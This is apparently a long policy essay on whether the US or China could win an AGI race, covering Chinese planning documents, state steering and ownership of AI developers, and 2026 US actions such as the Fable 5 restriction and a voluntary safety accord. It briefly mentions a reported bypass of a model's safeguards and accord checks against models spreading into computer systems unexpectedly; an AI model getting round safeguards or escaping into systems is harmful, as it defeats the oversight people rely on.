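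A lot depends on whether China's approach is a choice or a response to a shortage of chips. Chan gives both explanations in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. If the shortage explains most of it, Chinese behaviour should change once chips are plentiful, much as the believer predicted. But his article also reports that Beijing limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chip to protect Chinese chipmakers after Washington relaxed its controls, which suggests a choice. Leaders who expected AGI to arrive within a few years and decide the balance of power would have had a strong reason to buy every chip on offer.

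Even so, Chan's evidence doesn't rule out a Chinese victory. Aschenbrenner expects much of superintelligence's military value to come from robot factories that can produce weapons in enormous numbers. A country that already makes robots cheaply and uses AI throughout its industry might gain more from matching the leader's models than the leader did from building them first.

### One clause, two readings

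In March 2026, China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. Both sides often cite one of its clauses, 探索通用人工智能发展路径. Xinhua, the state news agency, translates it as "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence" in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, translates 通用人工智能 as "general-purpose AI" in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments on the plan. In the same collection, Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, reads the term as AGI.

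The term *tongyong rengong zhineng* is ambiguous. *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* can mean either "general" or "general-purpose". The phrase is the usual Chinese translation of AGI, but it can also describe any model that can do many different tasks, such as ChatGPT.

People who read the plan's term as AGI can say that Beijing has now written the goal into its most important planning document. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. A LessWrong post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, treats the clause as a commitment. One commenter objects that the term has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017. Another replies that five-year plans matter more than the 2017 plan because they usually influence which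 provincial leaders win promotion, so this clause will commit state resources.

Costigan thinks the drafters meant AI with many uses, and that "pathways" points to a distant goal. She notes that the government's 2026 work report left the term out, so it was important enough for the five-year plan but too remote for the one-year plan. An earlier use of the term supports her reading. The Politburo used it in spring 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. Party media usually explain such announcements afterwards, and ChinaTalk's sceptic recalls that a couple of months later the *People's Daily* contrasted general-purpose AI with specialised AI. The newspaper was writing about systems that can do several tasks, and called them an early-stage technology.

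The clause on AGI is weak in either translation, so choosing between them doesn't settle how committed Beijing is. The same sentence encourages innovation in multimodal AI, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, but for AGI it only calls for exploring possible paths. It sets no deadline or budget for AGI and puts nobody in charge. The plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous one, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, so the drafters had room to say more about AGI if they had wanted to. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* interprets the plan's main message as the broad use of AI across the economy.

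Xinhua still chose the English words most likely to remind foreign readers of a race, which suggests that Beijing does not mind being seen as interested in AGI. The clause also gives officials who want to fund AGI research a line to cite.

### Leaders, ministries, local governments and founders

Much of the disagreement comes from treating China as a single actor. Party leaders talk about AI as a source of growth and national strength. In July 2026 Xi gave the opening speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects specialists' impressions of the conference for the Asia Society. One specialist, Kristy Loke, thinks Xi's stress on openness implicitly rejects the idea that a lead of a few months could be decisive. But a speech to foreign guests is weak evidence of what leaders think in private.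 The same month, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities were considering export restrictions on China's most advanced models. Graylin says the heads of the laboratories reported no pressure to close their models.

Ministries turn the leaders' slogans into funding programmes that divide the money among many technologies. When the industry ministry made AGI a focus of one funding round, it grouped AGI with humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse, and the projects involved data centres with just 1,024 AI chips. In July 2026 the ministry and six other departments invited bids for 24 tasks, ranging from brain-inspired intelligence to power equipment and industrial software (Ma, 2026, *China launches innovation task program targeting AI, robotics and key tech*).

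Local governments use the term AGI most freely. The Jamestown Foundation reports that in 2023 the city of Beijing promised to pool compute, pay for research on large models and look for new paths to AGI. Anhui province made a three-year plan for general AI and offered subsidies, some worth millions of dollars, to projects that set up there. Inner Mongolia held a general AI competition that attracted more than 120 companies. But Graylin and colleagues report that regional leaders are judged on jobs, business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. A robotics park can improve all four, so an official has good reason to call it an AGI project when the central government favours the term.

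Some company founders talk about AGI much as their American rivals do. Liang has said AGI is DeepSeek's destination, and Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, has called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, thinks AGI is certain and names superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Baidu's Robin Li disagrees and says nobody yet knows how to reach AGI. Chan treats Liang and Wu as exceptions in an industry that talks little about AGI. The exceptions matter because only one company would need to succeed.

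Graylin found at the Shanghai conference that Chinese laboratories generally define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. A system that could do most human intellectual work would also count as AGI under many Western definitions. But Americans such as Aschenbrenner expect AGI to lead to an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage, while the Chinese laboratories expect a very useful product. A Chinese company could therefore reach AGI first without the government joining a race. For the state to win, the Party would then have to take control of the company's work.

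### No central AGI programme so far

Beijing's announcements from late 2026 are about using AI, supplying it with data and building chips for it. In October the Party and the cabinet issued guidelines on advanced technology, described in Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*. They plan to use the "new nationwide system", another translation of the new national system, to speed up landmark products, and to apply AI+ to cars, phones and humanoid robots. They also warned officials against "swarm-like" rushes into new industries and threatened to hold them responsible for major losses from blind investment. A trillion-dollar training cluster would need an exemption from such limits on investment.

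Later that month Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang attended the launch of National Data Group, a new state company. The Russian-language report *Китай создал государственную компанию для развития ИИ и управления национальными данными* (2026) says the company will combine national data resources and share them between industries and regions. It could supply an AGI project with data, but it is not an AI laboratory. The industry ministry's priorities include fast chips and basic algorithms, according to 24 часа's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона*, which covers a briefing on an AI+ event running from 1 to 3 December. The ministry also wants more research on brain-inspired AI and on world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change. These are close to the Wuhan institutes' interests, but the ministry presented them as promising research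 fields, alongside figures on how many factories use AI.

The Five-Year Plan's section on computing comes closest to a change of course. Triolo reports in DigiChina's collection that planners will explore "ultra-large" computing clusters, and Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China describes a national network that would send work to underused data centres. Concentrating compute was one of the signs ChinaTalk told its readers to watch for. However, Schaefer explains the network as a way to waste fewer scarce chips. The plan also does nearly the opposite of merging leading companies into one project, since, as Ben Murphy of CSET points out, it gives them more freedom to choose their own technical routes.

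A secret military programme is harder to rule out. Janes, which publishes defence intelligence, reports that the Five-Year Plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI, autonomous weapons and networked information. The Chinese army's newspaper has published an article on how AGI would change war. In 2025 the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence of a Chinese AGI effort directed from the top, but he acknowledged that he could not see into the defence sector. Electricity use would reveal a Chinese project on Aschenbrenner's scale, as it would an American one, but not a smaller research programme.

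None of this refutes Aschenbrenner, because he predicted that China's leaders would be late to take AGI seriously and set no date. But the American spending boom that he expected to prompt them is well under way. DeepSeek's success in 2025 also showed them that a Chinese company could compete near the frontier. They responded with more adoption, more chips and some attention from Xi, but announced no national AGI project. The longer they wait, the more China will have to build or steal, and the less time it will have to do so.

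## The case that companies lead and governments steer them

If a company builds AGI first, a state can still win by taking control of that company, and some analysts expect governments to do this gradually. They think private developers will stay ahead because they have the researchers, the customers and most of the money, while governments gain influence over what the developers release, who may use it and where it runs. No government would need to own a leading developer or merge several into a centralised project. People disagree about how much control this would produce, and whether it would ever be enough for a state to treat a company's success as its own.

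### How control grows without ownership

The argument for soft nationalisation starts from three claims that most people in this debate accept. American companies lead in AI, advanced AI will matter for war and espionage, and the US government puts a very high value on military and technological superiority. Officials will therefore want more control as the models improve. The argument's distinctive claim is that they will choose the least disruptive measures that meet their security concerns, and will take ownership only if every combination of lighter measures fails.

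State ownership would be very disruptive. Google and Meta are each worth more than a trillion dollars, and their AI laboratories are integrated into the rest of the business, so the state could not easily take over the laboratories alone. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, was worth about $3 trillion in 2024. Investors would fight a takeover in court and in Congress. Many officials also credit the American lead to competition between private firms, and would worry about losing that lead.

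The lighter measures cover almost everything a developer does, and several have American precedents.

| Area | A light measure | A heavy measure |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Developers report large training runs and accidents | Officials work permanently inside the company, as inspectors do at nuclear power plants |
| Management | The government has an advisory seat | The government appoints directors and executives, as it did at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 |
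| Research | Large training runs need a licence | The government bans runs above a certain size |
| Customers | Developers check who their customers are | A government agency is the only distributor |
| Compute | Owners register their chips | The government decides who gets computing time |
| Staff | Key researchers need security clearances | Researchers work for the government |
| Shares | The government buys a minority stake | The government buys the whole company, as with the railway Conrail in 1976 |

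A government can use one of these levers heavily and leave the others alone, so it makes little sense to ask how nationalised a developer is overall. A state might decide who can buy a model without influencing what the researchers try next. Before AGI exists, control over research and management matters most to whether a state wins, because it affects whether the developer builds AGI first. Afterwards, control over customers matters more, because a state gains little over its rivals from a model they can also buy.

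"Soft nationalisation" is as loose a term as Aschenbrenner's "Project", since some lists of levers include ordinary government contracts and routine oversight. Governments closely supervise banks and drug companies, but few people would say that the state runs them. A forecast of soft nationalisation is informative only if it specifies a decision that the company would have made differently on its own.

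### From visibility to seizure

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* gives a more specific forecast of the path the United States will most likely follow. In the first stage, visibility, developers report to the government on their models and computing clusters, submit models for testing, disclose incidents and meet security standards. In the second, conditional permission, officials get access to the largest training runs and a say over some releases. They might limit a dangerous model to approved users whose identity the developer has checked, or stop the developer from publishing the model's weights.

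The third stage is operational integration. Developers do classified work in secure facilities, the armed forces and intelligence agencies come to depend on their models, and the government directs some of the developers' capacity. In return, the companies get priority for chips and electricity. Seizure would come last, and only if the government found the earlier measures inadequate or a crisis struck.

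The Cairo Review gives four developments that could push Washington into the third stage or past it:

- a model that crosses a widely recognised threshold in hacking, biology, strategic planning or independent research
- a major training run or jump in ability that officials discover too late or cannot check for themselves
- military dependence on the models, which would lead the armed forces to demand guaranteed access and the power to override the developer
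- a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough

Without such a shock, the article predicts that the leading developers will end up like defence contractors, privately owned but dependent on the state, with cleared staff and an obligation to put the government first in an emergency. Seizing them would raise questions about compensation, liability, patents, competition law and the Constitution that no administration could settle quickly. This is a good argument against nationalisation in ordinary times, but it is weaker in a national emergency, when governments often act first and argue about compensation later.

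### Why Beijing might not need to seize anything

The Chinese state has far more leverage over private firms than the American government has. It can use cybersecurity reviews, data rules, model registration, procurement, compute allocation and informal guidance through the Party. Many people in Washington assume that Beijing could nationalise its AI companies overnight, but the Cairo Review argues that this leverage makes formal seizure less likely, since officials who can already get cooperation have less reason to take over a company. It calls the Chinese approach "state steering".

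Seizing a company could also weaken it. China's best developers rely on elite engineers, contact with researchers abroad and freedom to experiment. If the state took one over, it might lose the people who made the company valuable, and a laboratory that answered mainly to officials could fall behind even with plenty of state compute. So the state supports the companies instead. It pays for computing platforms, writes standards, organises consortia and encourages big state-owned enterprises to invest in compute and work with AI firms.

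Beijing might go further if an indispensable company resisted guidance, if a model caused a serious accident or political unrest, or if war over Taiwan looked close. It might also do so if it found evidence that an American laboratory had crossed a dangerous threshold, or discovered that Chinese companies were training on foreign clusters outside its control. Even then, according to the article, Beijing would probably tighten licensing, place Party officials deeper inside the firm and issue direct instructions before resorting to expropriation.

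The article also reports no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in China's military-industrial complex, whereas American intelligence agencies and the Pentagon use models from several American laboratories. Because China's military is secretive, the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that the laboratories are not deeply involved. Still, China has more power to command its developers, and it has not obviously drawn them further into military work than the United States has.

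### Who owns the Chinese developers

Share registers give partial evidence of how far the Chinese state steers AI companies. *Built and Owned* (2026), a report by WireScreen, a firm that traces ownership through Chinese company filings, examines five independent developers as of 6 August 2026.

| Developer | Founders | State investors |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng has an economic interest of 81.6% | 0.28%, through a national AI fund |
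| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin holds 51.8% | 18.1%, spread over 18 government bodies |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie's vehicles hold 22.7% of the shares; they had 72.1% of the votes at its January listing | No figure |
| Zhipu | Eight shareholders acting together hold 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% for Tsinghua University |
| StepFun | Register under revision | Shanghai state investors joined its January round; no percentage yet |

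None of the five began as a state-owned company. State money came later, usually through investment funds. The technology companies Tencent and Alibaba are also important investors, although both make frontier models of their own. Tencent has invested in all five, and Alibaba in three.

Moonshot is the most striking case. Its Beijing company has 13 direct shareholders, and none of them is a government body. To find the state's share, WireScreen traced each fund and partnership back to the people and institutions behind it. In a hypothetical example, if a pension fund supplies 40 per cent of the money in an investment fund that owns 10 per cent of a company, the pension fund has a look-through interest of 4 per cent in the company, even though it isn't on the company's register. Adding up the state's look-through interests in Moonshot produced the figure of 18.1 per cent.

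The largest part, 7.4 per cent, belongs to the National Council for Social Security Fund, which invests for China's pension system. Shenzhen's finance bureau has 2.7 per cent, the national agency that supervises state-owned enterprises has 1.3 per cent, the city of Yangzhou has 1 per cent, and the smallest holder, a district office, has 0.1 per cent. These bodies have different jobs and answer to different levels of government, and they may never have discussed Moonshot with each other. In most investment funds the manager votes the shares, so together they may control far less than 18.1 per cent of the votes. The filings therefore don't support treating the figure as the Party's share of the company.

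The figure could also be too low. WireScreen records state enterprises (4.5 per cent) and government guidance funds (3.6 per cent) separately and warns against adding them to the total. It also leaves out the 1.8 per cent held by state-linked insurers.

A bigger limit is that Chinese filings do not cover holding companies abroad. Most of these companies started with one, often in the Cayman Islands, which owns or controls the business in China, and foreign venture investors usually hold their shares in it. Yang's 51.8 per cent is therefore his share of the Beijing company, and his share of the whole group could be quite different. Press estimates of Alibaba's stake in Moonshot range from the mid-teens to 36 per cent, and the company has confirmed neither end of that range. MiniMax is the exception among the five, because its parent is listed in Hong Kong and publishes a register for the whole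 group.

WireScreen adds that ownership is different from control, because voting rights, board seats and nominee shareholders can separate the two. It calculated the figures for Liang and for Moonshot's state investors itself, and Zhipu's 30.2 per cent comes from a listing prospectus.

### DeepSeek's shares, votes and orders

DeepSeek shows how much the answer can change with the measure. In May 2026, Lazarus (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* that the company had just taken its first outside investment from the Chinese government, led by the fund that finances China's biggest chipmakers. But the deal had not closed, and its final terms were very different.

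DeepSeek raised more than $7.4 billion in a funding round that closed in June. The state investor, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, put in around $150 million, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. The fund had at one point planned to lead the round. Liang, the founder, contributed around $3 billion of his own money. The state supplied about 2 per cent of the new capital and Liang about 40 per cent. At a valuation of a little over $50 billion, $150 million buys about 0.3 per cent of the company, close to WireScreen's figure of 0.28 per cent.

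Liang's hedge fund had paid for everything before that round, so "state-funded" is a poor description of how DeepSeek came to compete at the frontier. Lazarus has better evidence for the wider trend in her headline. According to the research firm PitchBook, government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025.

Most outside investors in DeepSeek had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and a five-year ban on selling. Only the state fund invested directly, with voting rights and freedom to sell. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* attributes these terms to a report by The Information that Reuters could not verify. Tencent apparently has less say in the company than the government does, although it invested about ten times as much.

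CIW's newsletter article *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* concludes that anyone doing business with DeepSeek is in effect dealing with Liang and Beijing. That may be true, but the vote is poor evidence for it, because a shareholder with 0.28 per cent cannot outvote a founder with more than 80 per cent. The state's special terms are better evidence about the relationship, since Liang could refuse votes to Tencent but either could not or did not want to refuse them to the state.

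Even the founder's share depends on whether one counts votes or economic value. CIW puts his control at about 84 per cent, based on an April registry filing in which he held 34 per cent directly and a partnership he controlled held the other 66 per cent. That gave him all the votes, so the 84 per cent is more likely to be his share of the economic value. WireScreen's 81.6 per cent dates from after the June round and is explicitly an economic interest.

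Governments can also steer companies through legal orders. In late April, Lazarus reports, China's main planning agency quietly told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without its approval. Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus had alarmed officials. The agency was acting as a regulator, so its order did not depend on how many shares the state owned. The government could presumably give DeepSeek the same order even if it had never invested in the company.

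It is harder to tell whether the state influences DeepSeek's research. DeepSeek has helped Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers get their products to run powerful models, and it is moving more of its training onto domestic chips, as Beijing wants. But American export controls give any Chinese developer a commercial reason to do the same, so we can't tell from these moves whether DeepSeek is following orders or protecting itself. Liang has told investors that the company will keep releasing open-source technology, a policy he has also defended in public, so an order to stop publishing weights would be a clearer test.

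DeepSeek's ownership has changed since WireScreen recorded it. Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO* describes a second funding round that ran from July into the autumn, with Tencent and the battery maker CATL among the investors and a Shanghai listing planned for early 2027. Unless they bought more shares, Liang and the state fund now both own smaller percentages. A listing would give Chinese regulators another form of power over the company, again without the state buying a share.

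### The Pentagon, Mythos and Fable 5

American developers negotiated repeatedly with their government in 2026, and the results did not progress steadily through the stages. The first public clash came early in the year, when the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits on military use of its models. Anthropic had already put its model Claude into classified systems, but it refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review describes the dispute as being about whether the supplier or the state decides where lawful use ends. Anthropic had entered the relationship by choice, and the government, as a customer, could withdraw its business. It would have needed some stronger legal power to force Anthropic to drop the limits.

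In the spring, by contrast, a company imposed the restriction itself, without any government order. Anthropic judged its model Mythos too good at finding weaknesses in software for general release, and gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. It also offered to help the government defend against the risks. By early June, according to press reports, the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, with Anthropic engineers working inside the agency.

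The Cairo Review argues that by being cautious, Anthropic conceded the main premise behind state control, that some models are too consequential to launch like ordinary products. The argument has some merit, because a company that says its model is dangerous in the wrong hands has to explain why it should be trusted with that model. But a developer that restricts itself also removes one reason for the state to step in, and cooperating with Anthropic was easier for officials than building a comparable model would have been.

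In June President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, a few weeks after his administration pulled back an earlier draft. The order creates a 30-day channel for developers to show the government a model before release, with classified tests and protection for trade secrets. Participation is voluntary, and developers need no licence or advance approval. The government had more power in one respect under President Biden's 2023 order, which used the Defense Production Act to *require* developers of powerful models to share safety-test results until Trump revoked it in January 2025. Legal control over American developers has therefore gone down as well as up.

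The channel may be harder to refuse than it looks. Several AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access to new models and constant consultation about big launches. A company that needs export licences, electricity and government contracts has good reason to comply. But because this is only an expectation, a company could still bargain over it or test it by refusing.

The clearest act of compulsion came the same month, when the government directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, because officials believed that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said that the government gave no specifics and that the problem was too limited to justify such a broad restriction. Amazon's cloud division, which hosts Anthropic's models, had reportedly raised the alarm. The restriction was temporary, but while it lasted,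 officials kept the public from using a model that its developer considered ready for release.

The episode is good evidence that the government can stop a release, but much weaker evidence that it has an established power to do so, because it remained unclear who had the authority to decide. Cloud companies, intelligence agencies, the White House and the developer seem to have improvised. Amazon's part also complicates the idea of a contest between states and developers, because a cloud company that can see how customers use a model, and can switch it off, has some of the power that people usually attribute to the state.

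### Public stakes in AI companies

Government ownership entered the American debate at about the same time. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), Trump said on 5 June that the federal government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Under one plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, wanted to go further, while Anthropic stayed out. The Wire China described reported talks between the administration and the big laboratories about the government buying stakes before the laboratories listed on the stock market. In July OpenAI suggested that each leading AI company should hand over a 5 per cent stake.

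A stake of this kind is mainly financial. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented it as a way for the public to share in the gains from AI. A 5 per cent stake with no special rights would not let the government choose a company's directors or set its research goals. A "golden share", which lets its holder veto certain major decisions, would give the government more control at a fraction of the price. The administration already has one in U.S. Steel.

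The US government has already bought shares in many companies. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and notes that the administration acted without approval from Congress. Earlier governments mostly bought stakes during wars or financial crises, under laws that authorized the purchases. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 announced deals, including options to buy shares later, and puts the total at around $30 billion. Analysts told the newspaper that the legal authority for the way many of the deals are structured is untested. The purchases are concentrated in chips, minerals and quantum computing. As of December 2026, government stakes in the frontier AI developers still appear to be proposals.

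In November, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after removing him, allegedly under heavy lobbying from the White House, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). Trump said publicly that keeping Huang in charge mattered for the American lead over China. He also said he had thought about asking for a stake in Nvidia but had not brought it up. If the reports are right, the government influenced who runs the most important company in AI hardware without owning any shares in it, though the board could have refused.

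The Nvidia and DeepSeek cases together suggest that the size of a government's shareholding is a poor measure of its influence in both countries. Each government can put pressure on companies in which it owns little or nothing, mainly because it controls things they need, such as export licences, contracts, stock market listings and permission to raise money abroad.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

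At the end of September, Trump and six companies signed an accord on the safety of "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The White House was considering turning it into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

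The accord was still voluntary on 3 December, when officials met the signatories to agree on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the signatories as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will check that the models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

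All of this belongs to a mild version of the visibility stage. The company hires the auditor, and its own board judges whether it has kept its promises. A government inspector who could enter the building at any time would provide stronger oversight. The accord could not force a company to meet the January deadline, though a company that missed it would face embarrassment and perhaps a less friendly administration.

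In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Choosing an intelligence chief suggests that the White House sees advanced AI largely as a security matter, but the Force's announced tasks involve outreach. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says that it will reach out to consumers, religious groups, public interest groups, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Consultation gives the Force influence, and Clayton has powers of his own as intelligence director, but none of the announced tasks lets the Force order a developer to change a training run.

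The Justice Department has more power to compel companies. In November it announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, based on a memorandum from 13 October. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes it as coordinating investigations, prosecutions and lawsuits that involve AI, and as the department's main contact with Clayton's Force. Prosecutors can make a company hand over documents or take it to court, but only under existing laws. The task force also has more to do with protecting American developers than with commanding them. The memorandum directs prosecutors mostly at people who misuse AI, such as foreign agents, criminal organisations and fraudsters, and asks for policies that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

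By December, the United States had moved unevenly through the Cairo Review's stages. It had operational integration in some places, with a private company's engineers inside the NSA, and it had used conditional permission at least once, for Fable 5. But compulsory visibility, supposedly an earlier stage, was still mostly missing, and the government depended on developers to show it their models. The stages are better understood as separate kinds of control that a government can gain or lose in any order.

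### Could a crisis turn steering into command?

People who expect state control can accept almost all of this and reply that it describes peacetime. Aschenbrenner's forecast allows for companies to stay private and in the lead for years, until officials become frightened. They would say the record of 2026 gives little reason to expect companies to keep control after that. The government bought into dozens of companies without asking Congress. It also closed off access to a leading model over its developer's objections, without a settled procedure, in response to a disputed flaw in the product. It would presumably go further after a cyberattack that cut off power to a city.

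A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets the phrase as early contingency planning.

Gradual steering would also make a sudden takeover easier. Officials who test every new model would know which one to take, and developers whose staff have clearances and whose systems already run in secure facilities could move to government work quickly. Soft nationalisation could just as well be preparation for seizure, although it is usually presented as an alternative that satisfies the government's concerns at lower cost. Nothing in the 2026 record shows which of the two it is.

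Governments can use emergency powers to stop a company fairly easily, but forcing it to make discoveries is much harder. Officials can see whether a model is still available, but researchers can resign, or stay and do mediocre work, and officials may not know enough to notice. In 2026 the US government mostly used compulsion to stop companies from doing things. Restricting Fable 5 reduced what Americans could use and gave the government no new ability. A state that can only stop its developers might even help its rivals to overtake them.

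This objection weakens as AI improves. If models could do the research themselves, as Aschenbrenner expects, officials would need only the weights, the data centres and a few people who knew how to run them. A mass resignation would no longer stop the work, so seizing a company would be more practical, and governments would also be more tempted to do it.

Beijing has more powers that it can use at short notice, but according to the Cairo Review, it risks interfering so much beforehand that its companies never reach the frontier. Washington risks leaving American companies alone until a crisis and then having to improvise. If an intelligence explosion lasted years, either government would have time to take charge of a company's project. If it lasted a few months, the decision might fall to whoever already controlled the model when it began, which in the United States at the end of 2026 would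 have been a company.

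## The case that no state wins outright

A government that took control of the leading developer in time would still have to turn the developer's model into power over other states. Some writers doubt that it could do this before its rivals caught up, in which case AGI might leave a balance of power much like today's. Others expect rivals to attack first, or expect the leading state to lose control of its AI. No state would win in those cases either, but everyone might be worse off.

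### What would the winner do with a year's lead?

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks supporters of an American project to suppose that the United States reaches AGI with China a year behind, or two at most. China would then know that AGI is possible, be able to copy or steal much of the method, and have strong reasons to hurry. Gwern asks what the United States would do before China caught up. It could hack Chinese AI programmes on a huge scale, or lobby the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. It could share the technology with Beijing or license it. Or it could take no action against China and enjoy a year of very fast economic growth until the Chinese systems arrived. Gwern suspects that a real government would avoid the drastic options and settle for a stopgap.

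The United States faced this problem after 1945, when it alone had the atomic bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build one. Gwern thinks an attack could in theory have preserved the monopoly, but that no American government would ever have launched one. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

Supporters of racing could answer that the AGI systems would find a solution. Gwern calls this unserious, because the systems might only suggest plans that the government had already refused to carry out. That objection holds if those plans are the only options, but a system much better than people at engineering and strategy might find others, such as a way to disable a rival's data centres without killing anyone. Aschenbrenner's proposed non-proliferation regime is also a partial answer, though China would accept it only if it liked the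 terms or could not refuse. The better reply to Gwern is that AI could advance a great deal in one year during an intelligence explosion.

### How a short lead could become a large one

If the leader's models become able to do its researchers' work, the leader could run thousands of copies day and night to design experiments and improve algorithms. Each new generation of models would do this work better than the last. A follower a few months behind would still rely mostly on people. It might reach the same point only a few months later, but by then the leader would have made progress that used to take several years.

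A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every four months. A follower four months behind can then do tasks half as long as the leader's. Now suppose the leader's progress becomes ten times faster, so that each doubling takes about 12 days, while the follower continues at the old pace until it reaches the same point four months later. By then the leader's task length has doubled ten times, making it 1,024 times longer. If the follower's models can do a day's work unaided, the leader's can do a project that would take a person about four years of working days. If the follower then speeds up in the same way, the leader's tasks remain about a thousand times longer than the follower's for as long as both keep up the faster pace.

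The result changes a great deal with small changes in the assumptions.

| What happens after the leader speeds up | Leader's task length relative to the follower's, four months later |
|---|---|
| The follower continues at the old pace | About 1,000 times |
| The follower immediately reaches five times the old pace, perhaps by using the leader's public models for research | 64 times |
| The follower steals the leader's model after two months, then improves it at half the leader's speed | About 6 times |
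| The leader's faster progress lasts only one month | About 10 times |

If the leader's burst of progress lasts only a month, its advantage is temporary, because the ratio falls back to two once the follower has had its own month of fast progress. The leader would have to act within about four months, which makes Gwern's question harder to answer.

All these figures measure the length of tasks that models can complete, and nobody knows how to convert that into military power. A state whose models can complete four-year projects is not a thousand times stronger in war than one whose models can do a day's work.

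Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether any developer could get far enough ahead to dominate. They suggest that dominance may depend more on the size of the gap than on reaching a particular level. A state with level-30 AI might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. They also cite an argument that extra compute and data bring diminishing returns, so each new advance takes the leader more resources than a follower needs to copy the last one. But better algorithms might escape them, at least for a while, and an intelligence explosion would probably depend heavily on algorithms.

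### From better models to power over rivals

Even a state with a very large lead in AI would have to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence could give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it stopped a nuclear power from credibly threatening retaliation. They point out that the United States might win an all-out war with China today, but is not willing to lose a major city in the process.

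This standard is hard to meet. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 warheads, and each attempt was independent, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. Missile defences, or a single attack that disabled the whole command system, could improve those odds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI might help an attacker locate missiles and submarines or guide autonomous weapons against command centres. They add that even the impression that an enemy can do these things is dangerous, because a state that fears losing its weapons has to keep them ready to fire at short notice.

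A leader might also try to win by outproducing everyone else. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to do this, but factories take time to build. Even if the leader's factories could double their output every year, output would rise by only about 26 per cent during the four months in which its task length grew a thousandfold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite historical research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe suggesting that armies take a long time to benefit from general-purpose technologies such as electricity. On this view, military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. But a new kind of weapon, or much better strategic decisions, might give the leader an advantage without large numbers.

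The same timing problem applies to Forethought's question of whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose a country with a quarter of world output grows by 30 per cent a year while everyone else grows by 3 per cent. After a year its share is still below 30 per cent, and it needs about 14 years to reach 90 per cent. A short head start therefore adds little to a country's share if its growth rate stays steady.

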